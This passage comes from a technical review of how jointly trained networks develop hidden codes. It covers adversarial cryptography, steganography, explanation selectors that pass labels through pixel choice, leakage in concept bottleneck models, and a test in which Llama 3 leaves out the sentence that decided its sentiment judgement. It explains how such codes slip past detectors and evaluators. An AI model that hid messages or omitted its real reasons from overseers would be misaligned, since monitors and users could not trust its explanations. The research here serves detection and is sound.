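They first trained it without Eve, a control that Abadi and Andersen had not reported. In all thirty runs, Alice and Bob communicated without errors, but none of the ciphers was secure. The cipher they printed ignored the key and sent the 8-bit plaintext with two pairs of bits swapped. Joint training gave the pair an arbitrary convention, the swaps, but with no reward for secrecy, the message stayed almost entirely readable.

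When Coutinho and colleagues added an Eve of the original kind, only four of sixty runs produced a one-time pad. One of the other ciphers shows how Eve's score can hide a leak. Writing ⊕ for XOR, p for plaintext bits and k for key bits, two of its eight ciphertext bits were

c₁ = p₃ ⊕ k₀ and c₃ = p₁ ⊕ k₀

The ciphertext bits for p₁ and p₃ use the same key bit, so XORing them cancels the key and leaves p₁ ⊕ p₃. Anyone with the ciphertext can therefore tell whether p₁ and p₃ are equal. But when the plaintext is random, Eve still can't tell whether two equal bits are both 0 or both 1. If it guesses the same value for both, it gets both right half the time and both wrong half the time, so its average accuracy is the same as chance.

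Two other pairs of bits in this cipher also share a key bit. The ciphertext therefore reveals three bits of information out of eight, even though an Eve scored on individual bits can do no better than guess. Real messages have patterns, so such leaks could be enough to recover the text. Coutinho and colleagues compared some of the learned ciphers to the Vigenère cipher, an old method that reuses its key and that cryptanalysts can break.

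They fixed this by giving Eve an easier task. It now received a ciphertext and two possible plaintexts, and had to decide which plaintext Alice had encrypted. With the cipher above, two random plaintexts would differ in at least one of the three leaked relations seven times out of eight, and Eve could then identify the right one with certainty. To defeat this Eve, Alice and Bob had to remove leaks that the earlier score had missed. The table shows how many runs learned a one-time pad.

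| Key length | No Eve | Eve recovers the plaintext | Eve chooses between two plaintexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 0 of 10 | 2 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 8 bits | 0 of 10 | 2 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 16 bits | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The change of question was probably not the only cause of the improvement. Eve also got twenty training batches for each one Alice and Bob got, up from two, and the team enlarged Eve's network until it was good at breaking this type of cipher. Alice and Bob's network could also easily represent a one-time pad. Still, Alice and Bob trained jointly in every column, and the kind of code they learned depended heavily on what Eve could do.

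### Ciphertext that has to look like a photograph

Steganography hides the existence of a secret message, usually by placing it inside something ordinary that won't attract attention. Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Generating steganographic images via adversarial training*, applied the three-network set-up to this problem. Alice receives a photograph and a string of random bits and produces an altered photograph. Bob has to recover the bits from the altered photograph alone, without a key. Eve receives both altered and unaltered photographs and estimates how likely each one is to be unaltered. Alice's loss combines the visible change to the photograph, Bob's errors and Eve's success. Because the photograph has an overt meaning, Alice and Bob learn a hidden code in the full sense, although the training was designed to produce one.

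The pair hid 100 to 400 bits in 32-by-32-pixel images, or roughly 0.1 to 0.4 bits per pixel. On photographs of celebrity faces, Bob recovered essentially all the bits after 150 training steps, while Eve's loss stayed at the level of random guessing.

Again, a detector trained afterwards did much better. Hayes and Danezis fixed Alice and trained a network with the same design as Eve on thousands of labelled examples. It distinguished altered from unaltered images with 90% accuracy on faces and 79% on a standard set of greyscale photographs. ATS, an existing detector, reached 95% and 83%. These detectors also caught Alice's images more often than those from three hand-designed methods, though the difference was sometimes only one percentage point.

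Hayes and Danezis also faced the problem of convention, because they could not guarantee that two people who trained the system separately on the same photographs would get the same code. They therefore proposed that one person train both networks and send the other an encrypted copy of the weights, about 70 megabytes. In their test, a Bob copied to a second computer recovered 99.1% of the messages. Alice and Bob could run on separate machines as long as they came from the same training run.

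Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *HiDDeN*, measured how much the traces of such codes vary between runs. Their system also trains a sender, a receiver and a detector together. It hid 52 bits in each greyscale patch of 16 by 16 pixels, or 0.203 bits per pixel, and the receiver got fewer than one bit in 100,000 wrong. The researchers then tested the images with ATS, a detection tool that generates its own training examples by running the hiding method. When ATS could run the same trained sender, it identified altered images with 98% accuracy. When it could run only five other senders, trained in the same way from different random seeds, its accuracy was 50%, no better than chance. Its accuracy against the three hand-designed methods was 68% to 70%.

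So separate runs left traces different enough that knowing the architecture and training data, and having five models from other runs, did not help detection. This fits the idea that each jointly trained pair settles on its own convention, but the test measured only whether ATS could detect hidden data, not whether a receiver from one run could read messages from another. An auditor may therefore have to train a detector on output from the particular sender under suspicion.

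Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues also trained pairs to withstand damage to the image. When a pair had trained without distortion, the receiver did no better than guessing on JPEG images, getting only half the bits right. JPEG compression had also ruined CycleGAN's reconstructions. But when the researchers simulated compression between the sender and the receiver during training, the receiver got 85% of the bits right on real JPEG images. A rewriting test is therefore much less informative if the pair has trained with the same kind of rewriting.

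This robustness has drawbacks. The messages in these experiments were only 30 bits long, spread over a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels. One version of the compression training also increased the average squared change in brightness to roughly 28 times that of the pair trained without distortion. The sender in the toy model also has to use a larger nudge when there is noise.

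## Explanation methods that pass the answer through the choice of pixels

A doctor who uses a neural network to read X-rays may want to know which parts of an image support its answer. Some explanation methods use two networks to find them. A selector receives the whole image and marks a few pixels as important, and a predictor receives only those pixels and predicts the diagnosis. If the predictor does well, the marked pixels seem to contain the evidence. The selector is the sender, the predictor is the receiver, and the partly hidden image is the message. The message's overt meaning is the content of the visible pixels, but the choice of pixels can also carry information.

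Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, examined two popular methods, L2X and INVASE, that train the selector and predictor jointly. Training maximises

average log-probability of the correct label − λ × number of features shown

where the predictor supplies the probability, a feature is one part of the input (here a pixel), and λ is the price of showing one. INVASE charges this price, while L2X sets a fixed limit on the number. Nothing in the objective requires the predictor to use the brightness of the pixels rather than their positions.

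### One pixel per digit

The team trained L2X on MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, and let the selector show one pixel per image. The predictor named 96.0% of the test digits correctly, against 97.8% for a network that received whole images. One pixel can't show the shape of a digit, so the selector had classified the digit itself and passed on the answer through the pixel's position. EVAL-X, an evaluator network that had never trained on the selector's choices, got 11.4% right from the same pixels, barely better than guessing.

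The paper's first lemma shows that the objective favours passing the answer through the choice of features. Suppose the label is a function of the input, there are no more classes than features, and the penalty rises with every feature shown. Then a jointly trained selector shows at most one feature at the optimum.

For example, the selector and predictor could use the first ten pixels of the top row to stand for the digits 0 to 9, in order. When the selector recognises a 7, it shows only the eighth pixel and replaces all the others with a special value that no real pixel has. The predictor detects that the eighth pixel is visible and answers 7. That pixel is probably black, like most of the top row, but its brightness doesn't matter.

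When λ is 0.01, the predictor can identify every digit with certainty from the code, so the log-probability is 0 and the total score is −0.01. A selector that shows 40 pixels of the digit's outline scores −0.40 at best. Showing nothing and giving each digit a probability of 10% scores −2.30. The code beats the outline for any positive λ. The code could use nine positions instead of ten, because showing no pixel can stand for the tenth digit.

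The proof counts the available messages. Naming one of ten digits takes 3.3 bits, while the position of one pixel among 784 can carry 9.6 bits and the positions of two can carry about 18. Another lemma extends the argument to labels that the input doesn't fully determine, because each choice of pixels can stand for a different set of probabilities.

There are about 8 × 10²⁸ ways to assign each of the ten digits its own pixel, and joint training lets the selector and predictor converge on the same one. *Hide&Seek* (2026) proves a related theorem that, for methods of this type, some selector and predictor can reach a lower loss than the intended solution by passing information through the pattern of hidden features, even when λ is small enough that the intended solution shows every important feature.

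These theorems describe the best solutions, which training may not find. For example, INVASE showed much the same pixels for every digit, and Jethani and colleagues attribute this to poor optimisation.

### Relevant evidence with the reason left out

In a subtler code, the selector shows features that do matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting deaths among patients with chest pain. If a patient's troponin, a blood measurement that indicates heart injury, is abnormal, a heart scan is informative. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector could show the heart scan for some patients and the X-ray for others, and never show troponin. The predictor can infer the troponin result from which image it receives, but a doctor reading the explanation would not learn that troponin played a role.

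A second lemma shows that joint training favours this omission whenever each branch of the decision uses a different set of features. The team tested this on three generated datasets, each with eleven features, where one feature determined which of the others affected the label. Three jointly trained methods selected the deciding feature in 24% to 62% of cases, depending on the method and dataset. REAL-X, the team's own method, selected it every time.

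### A predictor trained on random masks

REAL-X trains the predictor on images in which a coin flip determines whether each pixel is visible. The pattern of visible pixels is then unrelated to the digit, so the predictor can learn to identify the digit only from the pixel values. If the selector used the top-row code, the predictor would receive one black pixel from the edge of the image and treat it as almost no evidence.

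The selector trains against this predictor's answers. Engineers can train both networks in the same run, or train the predictor first and freeze it, with similar results. Either way, the predictor never learns from the selector's choices, so it can't learn a code hidden in them. EVAL-X is trained the same way as the REAL-X predictor but isn't used to train the selector.

The team also built BASE-X, a jointly trained method with the same optimisation procedure and type of penalty as REAL-X. It provides the kind of control that the CycleGAN experiments lacked. The table gives the percentage of MNIST digits named correctly.

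| Method | How the predictor trained | With its own predictor | Under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | Jointly | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | Jointly | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | Jointly | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | On random masks | 93.8 | 86.7 |

BASE-X lost 36 points under EVAL-X and REAL-X lost 7. This is good evidence that the coupling matters, but the size of the effect is less certain. For each method, the team chose the setting that showed the fewest pixels while keeping accuracy within 5% of the network that received whole images, which gave a λ of 10 for BASE-X and 5 for REAL-X. The higher λ pushed BASE-X harder to show few pixels, which would lower its score under EVAL-X even without a code.

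EVAL-X may also be unreliable on very sparse images. In training, a coin flip decides whether to show each of the 784 pixels, so nearly every training image shows between 350 and 434 of them, and an image with a few dozen is unlike anything the evaluator has trained on. The team compared EVAL-X with 2,048 separate networks, one for every possible set of features, and found only small differences, but they did this on the data with eleven features, where every set comes up regularly in training. The doubt hardly affects the single-pixel result, since the brightness of one pixel isn't enough to identify a digit reliably. It matters more for INVASE, whose choice of pixels was nearly constant and so could encode little about the answer.

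On chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% under EVAL-X, and BASE-X's fell from 74.3% to 51.7%. Jethani and colleagues report that REAL-X did better under EVAL-X, but the comparison somewhat favours REAL-X because its selector trains against a network very similar to the evaluator.

As a more independent check, two radiologists ranked the four methods for 50 X-rays by whether the visible parts contained enough information for a diagnosis. The average rank, where 1 is best, was 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. As outside readers, the radiologists could judge only what the images openly showed. But their rankings measure how useful the selections are to a doctor, which is not quite the same as whether the selections contain a code.

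The repair had little effect on accuracy. On the three generated datasets, REAL-X predicted 70.1%, 71.5% and 79.6% of labels correctly, compared with 71.3%, 71.4% and 80.6% for INVASE. However, REAL-X showed more features that were irrelevant to the label. In the worst case, they made up 10.7% of the features it showed, compared with 1.3% for INVASE on the same data.

### Retraining the evaluator lets it learn the code

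ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", is an older way to evaluate explanations. A network trained on whole images may behave oddly when many pixels are missing, so a change in its accuracy doesn't necessarily show that those pixels were important. ROAR therefore trains a new network on images with those pixels already removed.

Jethani and colleagues point out that the retrained evaluator can also learn the code. If it trains on the one-pixel images that L2X produces, it learns to associate a visible pixel in a certain position with the label 7, and it soon matches the original predictor. The explanation then scores highly even though it contains no evidence. EVAL-X does not learn the code because it does not train on those images.

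The usual form of ROAR hides the selected features instead of keeping them, and a large fall in accuracy counts as evidence of a good explanation. The single-pixel code would fail this version because the other 783 pixels still show the digit. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) uses an example with three coin flips to show that troponin-style omissions can pass.

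Let a, b and c each be 0 or 1 with equal probability. If c is 1, the label matches a 90% of the time. If c is 0, it matches b 90% of the time. The explanation shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0. Once ROAR hides the feature shown, the remaining two contain no information about the label, so the retrained network does no better than chance. The explanation therefore gets the best possible ROAR score, even though it never shows c, which determines whether a or b is shown.

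Other work has found further problems with retraining. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) proves that importance scores containing less information about a network can do better under ROAR. It also reports that simple processing unrelated to the network often improves an explanation's score, because blurry explanations tend to score better under ROAR. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) find that retraining also makes good explanations look bad, because retrained networks pick up useful information that the removal left behind.

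Cai and colleagues recommend retraining on only the most important features, or adjusting only the network's final layer to save time. This may suit the methods they study, which explain a network that has already been trained. With a jointly trained selector, though, retraining on only the selected features recreates the conditions that let an evaluator learn a code based on position. Adjusting only the final layer might limit this, since the earlier layers stay fixed.

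### What a selector can exploit in a fixed predictor

Jethani and colleagues argued that a predictor trained separately cannot make predictions from information encoded in the selections. The three coin flips show why this is too strong. The label matches a 90% of the time when c is 1 and 50% of the time when c is 0, so a predictor trained on random masks learns that the probability of a match is 70% when it receives only a. But the selector can look at c and show a only when c is 1. The predictor still gives the match a probability of 70%, but it is now right 90% of the time.

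Under REAL-X's objective, ignoring the penalty for showing features, always showing a scores −0.61 on average. Choosing between a and b according to c, without showing c, scores −0.44. Showing c together with the relevant one of a and b scores −0.33. This last, honest explanation therefore scores best if the selector can show two features and the penalty is low enough, but hiding the use of c scores best if the selector can show only one.

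Puli and colleagues found this behaviour in REAL-X too. When they limited it to one feature on generated data, it left out the deciding feature for at least 80% of inputs. They also built images from four patches, in which the colour of one patch determined whether the upper or lower picture of an animal set the label. When limited to one patch, REAL-X showed the relevant animal and left out the colour for every image in the dataset. In the earlier experiments, where REAL-X always showed the deciding feature, it could select any number of features, with a penalty for each. Separate training therefore works better when the selector can show all the relevant evidence.

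Another remedy changes what the predictor receives in place of hidden features. In *Explainability as statistical inference*, Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023) place L2X, INVASE and REAL-X in a common mathematical framework and identify the replacement of hidden features as a weak point. If every hidden pixel becomes zero, the predictor can often detect which pixels the selector chose. They make the choice harder to detect by filling the gaps with several random but plausible completions, and report that this leads to more reasonable selections. Like the noise added to CycleGAN's images, this leaves less room for a hidden code, and it can be used with either joint training or a fixed predictor. It would not solve the coin-flip problem, because a fixed predictor that knows the true probabilities and averages over plausible values of b and c still arrives at 70%.

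Text gives a selector even more to exploit. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) tested EVAL-X on film reviews. They had a classifier label each review positive or negative, then selected the words in the review most strongly associated with that label in the training data. They used no other information about how the classifier had reached its answer. EVAL-X recovered the correct label for 83.7% of reviews from ten words and 92.4% from a hundred, while the classifier's accuracy was 92.5%. Hsia and colleagues counted a drop of more than ten points as detection, so both selections passed, but selections of one or five words did not.

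With access to the evaluator, a single well-chosen word was enough to match the classifier's accuracy. Without access, Hsia and colleagues trained four substitutes from different random seeds and chose words by majority vote, which passed the test with 50 or more words. But in the HiDDeN experiments, five senders trained from other seeds were useless for detecting hidden data. The results probably differ because the steganography networks had developed private conventions, while any network trained on film reviews learns that "terrible" usually means a bad film.

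A human reader knows this too, so these selections aren't a hidden code in the full sense. They are more like a lawyer's quotations from a witness, which are genuine and understandable to anyone but chosen to support a conclusion already reached. Training the predictor separately removes private conventions but does not prevent this kind of selection.

Puli and colleagues define encoding in a way that covers both problems. An explanation encodes the label if the selector's choice of features gives information about the label beyond what the values of those features give. Their evaluation method, STRIPE-X, subtracts a multiple of this extra information from the EVAL-X score. In the coin-flip example, the choice adds about 0.10 nats, or 0.15 bits. With the multiplier of 20 from their experiments, the score for the concealed use of c falls from −0.44 to −2.48, while the score for always showing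 a stays at −0.61.

They proved that with a large enough multiplier, every explanation that encodes the label ranks below every one that doesn't. In practice, other networks have to estimate both parts of the score, and their errors can give a low score to an explanation that doesn't encode the label or a high score to one that does.

The researchers also applied STRIPE-X to Llama 3, a language model. Each review described the writer's day with one adjective and the film with another, and ended with a sentence that either left the adjectives as they were or swapped them. They asked Llama 3 to judge the film's sentiment and list all the words it had based its judgment on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the sentence that determined which one applied. Its STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the −0.69 threshold for encoding.

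Nobody had trained a receiver to read these lists, so a choice of evidence can leak information without joint training. The leak becomes a working code only if some receiver learns to use it. Engineers sometimes train smaller models on explanations from larger ones, and Puli and colleagues warn that a small model could then wrongly learn to ignore the inputs the explanations leave out.

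## Concept models trained jointly, in sequence and independently

A concept bottleneck model recognizes images in two steps. One network scores a photograph of a bird on a list of concepts that people have named, such as "black wings". A second network receives only those scores and predicts the label, here the species. The first network is the sender, the second is the receiver, and the scores are the message. Like a selector's choice of pixels, the scores can carry information beyond their stated meaning.

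These models are useful for testing the effect of joint training because their training data include the correct concepts as well as the correct labels. Engineers can therefore train the same two networks jointly, in sequence or independently.

### The same two networks, trained three ways

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues compared all three schemes in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Let x be an image, c its true concepts (a list of zeros and ones in the bird task) and y its label. The sender g turns x into scores, and the receiver f turns scores into a label. The loss L_C penalises wrong concepts, and L_Y penalises wrong labels.

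Independent: g minimises L_C(g(x), c), and f minimises L_Y(f(c), y)

Sequential: g minimises L_C(g(x), c) and then stays fixed, and f minimises L_Y(f(g(x)), y)

Joint: g and f together minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)

In independent training, the receiver learns from the true concepts but receives the sender's scores once it is in use. In joint training, λ sets the weight of the concept loss relative to the label loss. The label loss affects the sender only in joint training, so independent and sequential training produce the same sender.

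The knee task had 36,369 X-rays, ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs, and a severity grade from 0 to 3. The bird task had 11,788 photographs of 200 species and 112 yes-or-no attributes. Koh and colleagues also trained a standard network that ignored the concepts.

| Training | Typical error in knee grade | Wrong bird species | Wrong bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
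| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% | – |

On the knee data, the three schemes differed by no more than the variation between training runs. On the bird data, joint training reduced error by about four percentage points. It also made the attributes slightly more accurate, so someone who checked only attribute accuracy would have preferred the joint model.

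This doesn't prove that the joint model used a hidden code, since the label loss may have helped the sender learn better. Koh and colleagues ran a more informative test in which they replaced some of the predicted concepts with the true ones, as a radiologist might when working with the model. A receiver that relies on the overt meaning should do better with a more accurate message, and most did. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3, and the independent model did best when all ten were corrected. But a joint model with λ set to 0.01 instead of 1 did slightly worse with the true concepts than with its own predictions, because its receiver had learned to rely on features of the scores that the true concepts lacked.

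### How a score says more than yes

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that sequential training doesn't prevent this, even though the label loss never affects the sender. They generated points with two features, three mutually exclusive concepts and a yes-or-no label whose boundary cut across the concepts. A network given the true concepts predicted 74.5% of labels correctly. They then trained a sender on the concepts alone, froze it, and trained a receiver on its scores. The receiver predicted 95.9% of labels correctly, even though the sender identified the correct concept only 87.0% of the time.

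An invented example shows how this can happen. A sender typically adds up the evidence for a concept into a number z and converts it into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose the task is to tell crows from grackles, which both have black wings. A crow's wings are a fairly even black, and the evidence for "black wings" comes to 1.05. A grackle's wings are glossy and reflect more light, so the evidence comes to 0.45. The scores are 0.74 for the crow and 0.61 for the grackle.

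Both scores round to "yes", which is correct for both birds. A receiver that gets only the rounded answers can do no better than chance, but one that trains on the scores can learn to answer "crow" above 0.675 and "grackle" below it, and be right every time.

Training did not reward the sender for separating the species, and the concept loss would have been lower still if both scores had been 1. But a score reflects an image's distance from the sender's boundary between yes and no, which depends on many things besides the concept. Mahinpei and colleagues found that their three scores preserved most of the layout of the original two features, and that a network could predict 99.3% of labels from the scores. When they squeezed these unbounded scores into the range from 0 to 1, accuracy fell to 89.5%, still well above the 74.5% from the true concepts.

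In another test, the task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". The team removed all the 4s and 5s from the data, so the true answer to both questions was always no. A receiver trained on the scores still got 69% right, although the concepts themselves could support only 50%. The score for "is a 4" closely tracked the main way in which the images differed from one another, which helped the receiver tell odd from even.

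*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses two terms from information theory that fit this result. A representation is sufficient for a concept if it keeps all the information about it, and minimal if it keeps nothing else. The concept loss rewards sufficient scores but does not require them to be minimal.

### Counting the leaked bits

Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as the mutual information between the label y and the soft concepts ĉ (the graded scores), given the hard concepts c (the yes-or-no answers):

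I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here H is the uncertainty about the label, in bits. With equal numbers of crows and grackles, knowing that a bird has black wings leaves 1 bit of uncertainty and knowing its score leaves none, so the leakage is 1 bit. If a fifth of each species got the other's score, the receiver could be right 80% of the time and the leakage would be 0.28 bits.

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) estimates this quantity by training two classifiers to predict the label, one from the true concepts and the other from the true concepts and the scores together. The estimated leakage is the drop in average log loss from the first classifier to the second. On synthetic data, the estimate generally fell when the researchers built in less leakage, but it depended on the type of classifier and was sometimes negative, which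 true leakage can't be. In a preliminary test on joint models, estimated leakage fell as λ rose.

The definition has a blind spot. If the true concepts already determine the label, H(y | c) is zero, so the leakage is zero whatever the scores contain. This is nearly the case for the birds, because Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attributes. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, avoid the problem by measuring one concept at a time:

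leakage of concept i = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

A positive value means that the score for "black wings" reveals more about the species than the true answer does. The team's average over all concepts was close to zero for independently trained models with rounded concepts. In joint models, the average fell as λ rose but levelled off above zero, and it levelled off at a higher value when scores had no limits. Removing some concepts from the training data increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.

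Ordinary accuracy did not distinguish two of their joint models, trained on pictures of coloured shapes, because both got essentially every concept and label right. Replacing the scores with the true concepts made no difference to the label accuracy of the model with a λ of 0.1, but lowered that of the model with a λ of 0.01 by about 67 percentage points. The scores already rounded to the true answers, so this was a nearly perfect rewriting test that kept the yes-or-no meaning and removed only the grading. Some of the drop may have come from giving the receiver zeros and ones when it had been trained on values in between, but this model also had higher leakage scores. The true concepts were enough to determine the label, so the code was unnecessary.

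### Residue and code

Leakage in this sense depends only on the sender's scores. Independent and sequential training share a sender, so their leakage before rounding must be the same. Comparing a sender trained on concepts alone with one trained jointly therefore covers all three schemes.

Ragkousis and Parbhoo made this comparison on images of the digits 6, 8 and 9, with concepts such as length and thickness. They sorted the images into fifteen groups using a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the true concepts, then trained new trees to split each group further using the scores. Each final group in the new trees had to contain at least as many images as in the old one, so any further split had to come from information in the grading.

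In one group, the scores from the sender trained on concepts alone supplied 0.230 bits, and accuracy rose from 44.9% to 57.7%. The jointly trained sender's scores supplied 0.968 bits in the same group, and accuracy reached 80.7%. Three groups leaked with the sender trained on concepts alone, and six leaked with the jointly trained sender. The new trees had not taken part in the joint training, so the extra information must have been in the messages. This is direct evidence that joint training increased the leak, but it comes from one small dataset, and one group leaked only with the sender trained on concepts alone.

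A sender trained on concepts alone and a jointly trained sender leak for different reasons. The scores from a sender trained on concepts alone contain incidental extra information, and a receiver trained afterwards can learn to read it, as the toy model's receiver did when it amplified a stray nudge of 0.001. Under joint training, the label loss also trains the sender to encode in its scores more of the information the receiver needs.

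Ragkousis and Parbhoo's larger experiments give a rough idea of the size of each. The table shows the percentage of labels that one type of receiver predicted correctly. The digit task used all ten digits and six measurements of shape. The bird task kept 45 of the 112 attributes. The hospital task was to predict which intensive care patients would recover. The joint models had a λ of 0.1.

| Task | Independent, rounded | Independent, unrounded | Sequential | Joint |
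|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 46.3 | 45.1 | 52.3 | 98.2 |
| Birds | 56.1 | 53.7 | 65.2 | 72.3 |
| Intensive care | 82.7 | 82.6 | 83.3 | 83.7 |

On the digits, reading the residue added 6 points to the rounded model's accuracy, and joint training added another 46. Joint training also made the overt message less accurate, lowering concept accuracy from 89.9% to 83.4%. On the birds, reading the residue added 9 points and joint training another 7, with almost no loss of concept accuracy. In intensive care, neither made much difference. A network without a concept bottleneck reached 92.7% there, so there was useful information left to send, but the jointly trained sender conveyed hardly any of it.

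These differences are in accuracy, not bits, and joint training can also improve a sender in legitimate ways. Still, a jump as large as the one on the digits is hard to explain without a code. When λ was raised to 100, the joint model's accuracy on the digits fell to 56.1%, close to the sequential model's.

Mahinpei and colleagues tested a case where the missing information was independent of the named concepts. The label was whether at least two of three independent random numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. When the true values of those two concepts agree, which happens half the time, they determine the label. Otherwise both labels are equally likely, so the two concepts allow at most 75% accuracy. A joint model got over 90% for every λ up to 0.1. The team did not report results for a sequential model, so it is unclear how much of this was residue.

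A code does not always carry everything that would lower the training loss. Koh and colleagues placed each bird species on its own kind of background during training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. A jointly trained sender could have encoded the background in its scores, which would have misled the receiver during the test. Yet joint and independent models both got the species wrong 48.2% of the time, compared with 62.7% for the standard network.

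### What rounding and independent training remove

Rounding removes the grading from the message, so no receiver can use it, while independent training leaves the grading in place but the receiver never learns what it means. In the table above, rounding does not hurt an independent receiver's performance and even helps slightly. The loss comes from giving up a receiver that can use the graded scores. Compared with sequential training, the rounded independent model lost 6 points on the digits, 9 on the birds and less than 1 in intensive care. Compared with joint training, it lost 52, 16 and 1.

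That loss is a correction rather than a drawback when the extra accuracy was spurious, as it was in two experiments. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, generated clusters of points whose concepts had no connection with their labels. A receiver using the scores got 85.6% right, and one using rounded answers got 49.5%. In a version of the odd-or-even test with missing digits, rounding cut accuracy from 67.3% to 50.5%.

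In another of Lockhart and colleagues' datasets, points with one label always had an ambiguous concept, so uncertainty about the concept was real evidence about the label. Rounding cut accuracy from 99.7% to 51.9%. They recovered most of the lost accuracy, reaching 95.2%, by running the sender many times with random neurons switched off, rounding each answer and averaging the results. The rounded answers all matched when the concept was clear, so the average carried no extra detail, but they varied when it was ambiguous. When the ambiguity was slight, the method reached only 59.5%, compared with 99.5% for the raw scores.

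Uncertain scores also complicate the idea of a hidden code. An ordinary reader would take a score of 0.61 to mean "probably", which is part of its overt meaning, but the formula counts any help this gives in predicting the label as leakage. In one of Ragkousis and Parbhoo's models, the receiver separated red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers by whether the score for a solid breast pattern was above 70%. A birdwatcher could follow that reasoning, but nobody could follow the use of a "4" score to detect odd numbers.

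Rounding does not remove every leak. Suppose the sender wrongly predicts "no" for "black wings" on most grackles but hardly any crows. A receiver trained on the rounded predictions can learn that this mistake means "grackle". Training the receiver on the true concepts prevents this, because they don't contain the mistake. Rounding with independent training is therefore safer than rounding alone.

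Correct yes-or-no answers can help predict a label even when the concepts are meaningless. Mahinpei and colleagues replaced meaningful concepts with random ones, each recording only which side of a random dividing plane an image fell on. With a hundred of these concepts, digits could be correctly classified as even or odd 78.3% of the time from the true answers and 92.4% of the time from the sender's unrounded scores. The 78.3% involves no hidden code, since it comes from the answers' explicit content. Accurate prediction from a long list of concepts is therefore weak evidence that the concepts explain the label.

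*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) proposes penalising leakage during training instead of rounding the scores. It estimates the extra information the scores carry about the label and adds the square of that estimate to the loss, which penalises scores that reveal too little about the label as well as those that reveal too much. This keeps the scores graded, but its effectiveness depends on how well the estimate captures the leak.

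### The case for allowing some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that removing all leakage makes these models impractical, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. With only 22 of the bird attributes, an independently trained model identified 47.6% of birds. A joint model that passed the receiver 500 extra numbers alongside the 22 scores identified 73.3%, with nearly the same concept accuracy.

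To keep the receiver responsive to the concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga added a loss that penalizes wrong labels when the true concepts replace the predicted ones. With this loss, correcting concepts improved the joint model's predictions. For each species, the joint model's five inputs with the largest weights included an average of 4.3 of the independent model's top five. Without the loss, the overlap was only 2.0. Two independent models trained from different random seeds shared 4.5.

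This is good evidence that a leaky model can still use its concepts properly, but weaker evidence that people can understand its predictions. After several corrections, the leaky model did better than the independent model did with all 22 concepts corrected, so some of its accuracy came from information that the concepts don't contain. A reader who sees a large weight on "black wings" still can't tell what 500 unnamed numbers contribute together. But those numbers are in a separate part of the message, like the additional numbers in Augmented CycleGAN, so the reader at least knows that the explanation is incomplete.

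Parisini and colleagues describe a case where that would matter. A model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the model encodes signs of spread in the tumour grade score, a doctor who corrects the grade may unknowingly erase that information and change the recommendation for the wrong reason.

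A low leakage score does not guarantee a good explanation either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested four designs, with one training run each. On Parisini and colleagues' measure, an ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052, and two designs with richer representations of each concept scored 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth design scored lowest, at 0.002, because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

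## Hiding data from people in images read by a frozen network

Freezing the receiver is not a general safeguard against hidden codes. In the concept models, a receiver that had never trained on the sender's scores had no way to learn what their grading meant. A frozen network can't learn a private code either, because its weights never change, but a sender can still learn how the network already behaves and fit its message to that behavior.

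Kishore, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fixed Neural Network Steganography*, used this to hide data in photographs. Their receiver takes a picture and outputs a grid of numbers, which round to zeros and ones. Its weights can be entirely random, and they never change. There is no sender network either. An optimisation procedure starts from an ordinary photograph x and searches for the change d that minimises

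error(R(x + d), m), with no pixel value moving by more than a set limit

where R is the frozen receiver and m is the string of bits to send. Anyone who has R can then run the altered photograph through it and read the bits. If the weights are random, the two parties need to share only the network's design and the seed that generates the weights. Chu and colleagues attacked CycleGAN's receiver in much the same way, but that receiver had trained with a partner.

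### Why random weights are enough

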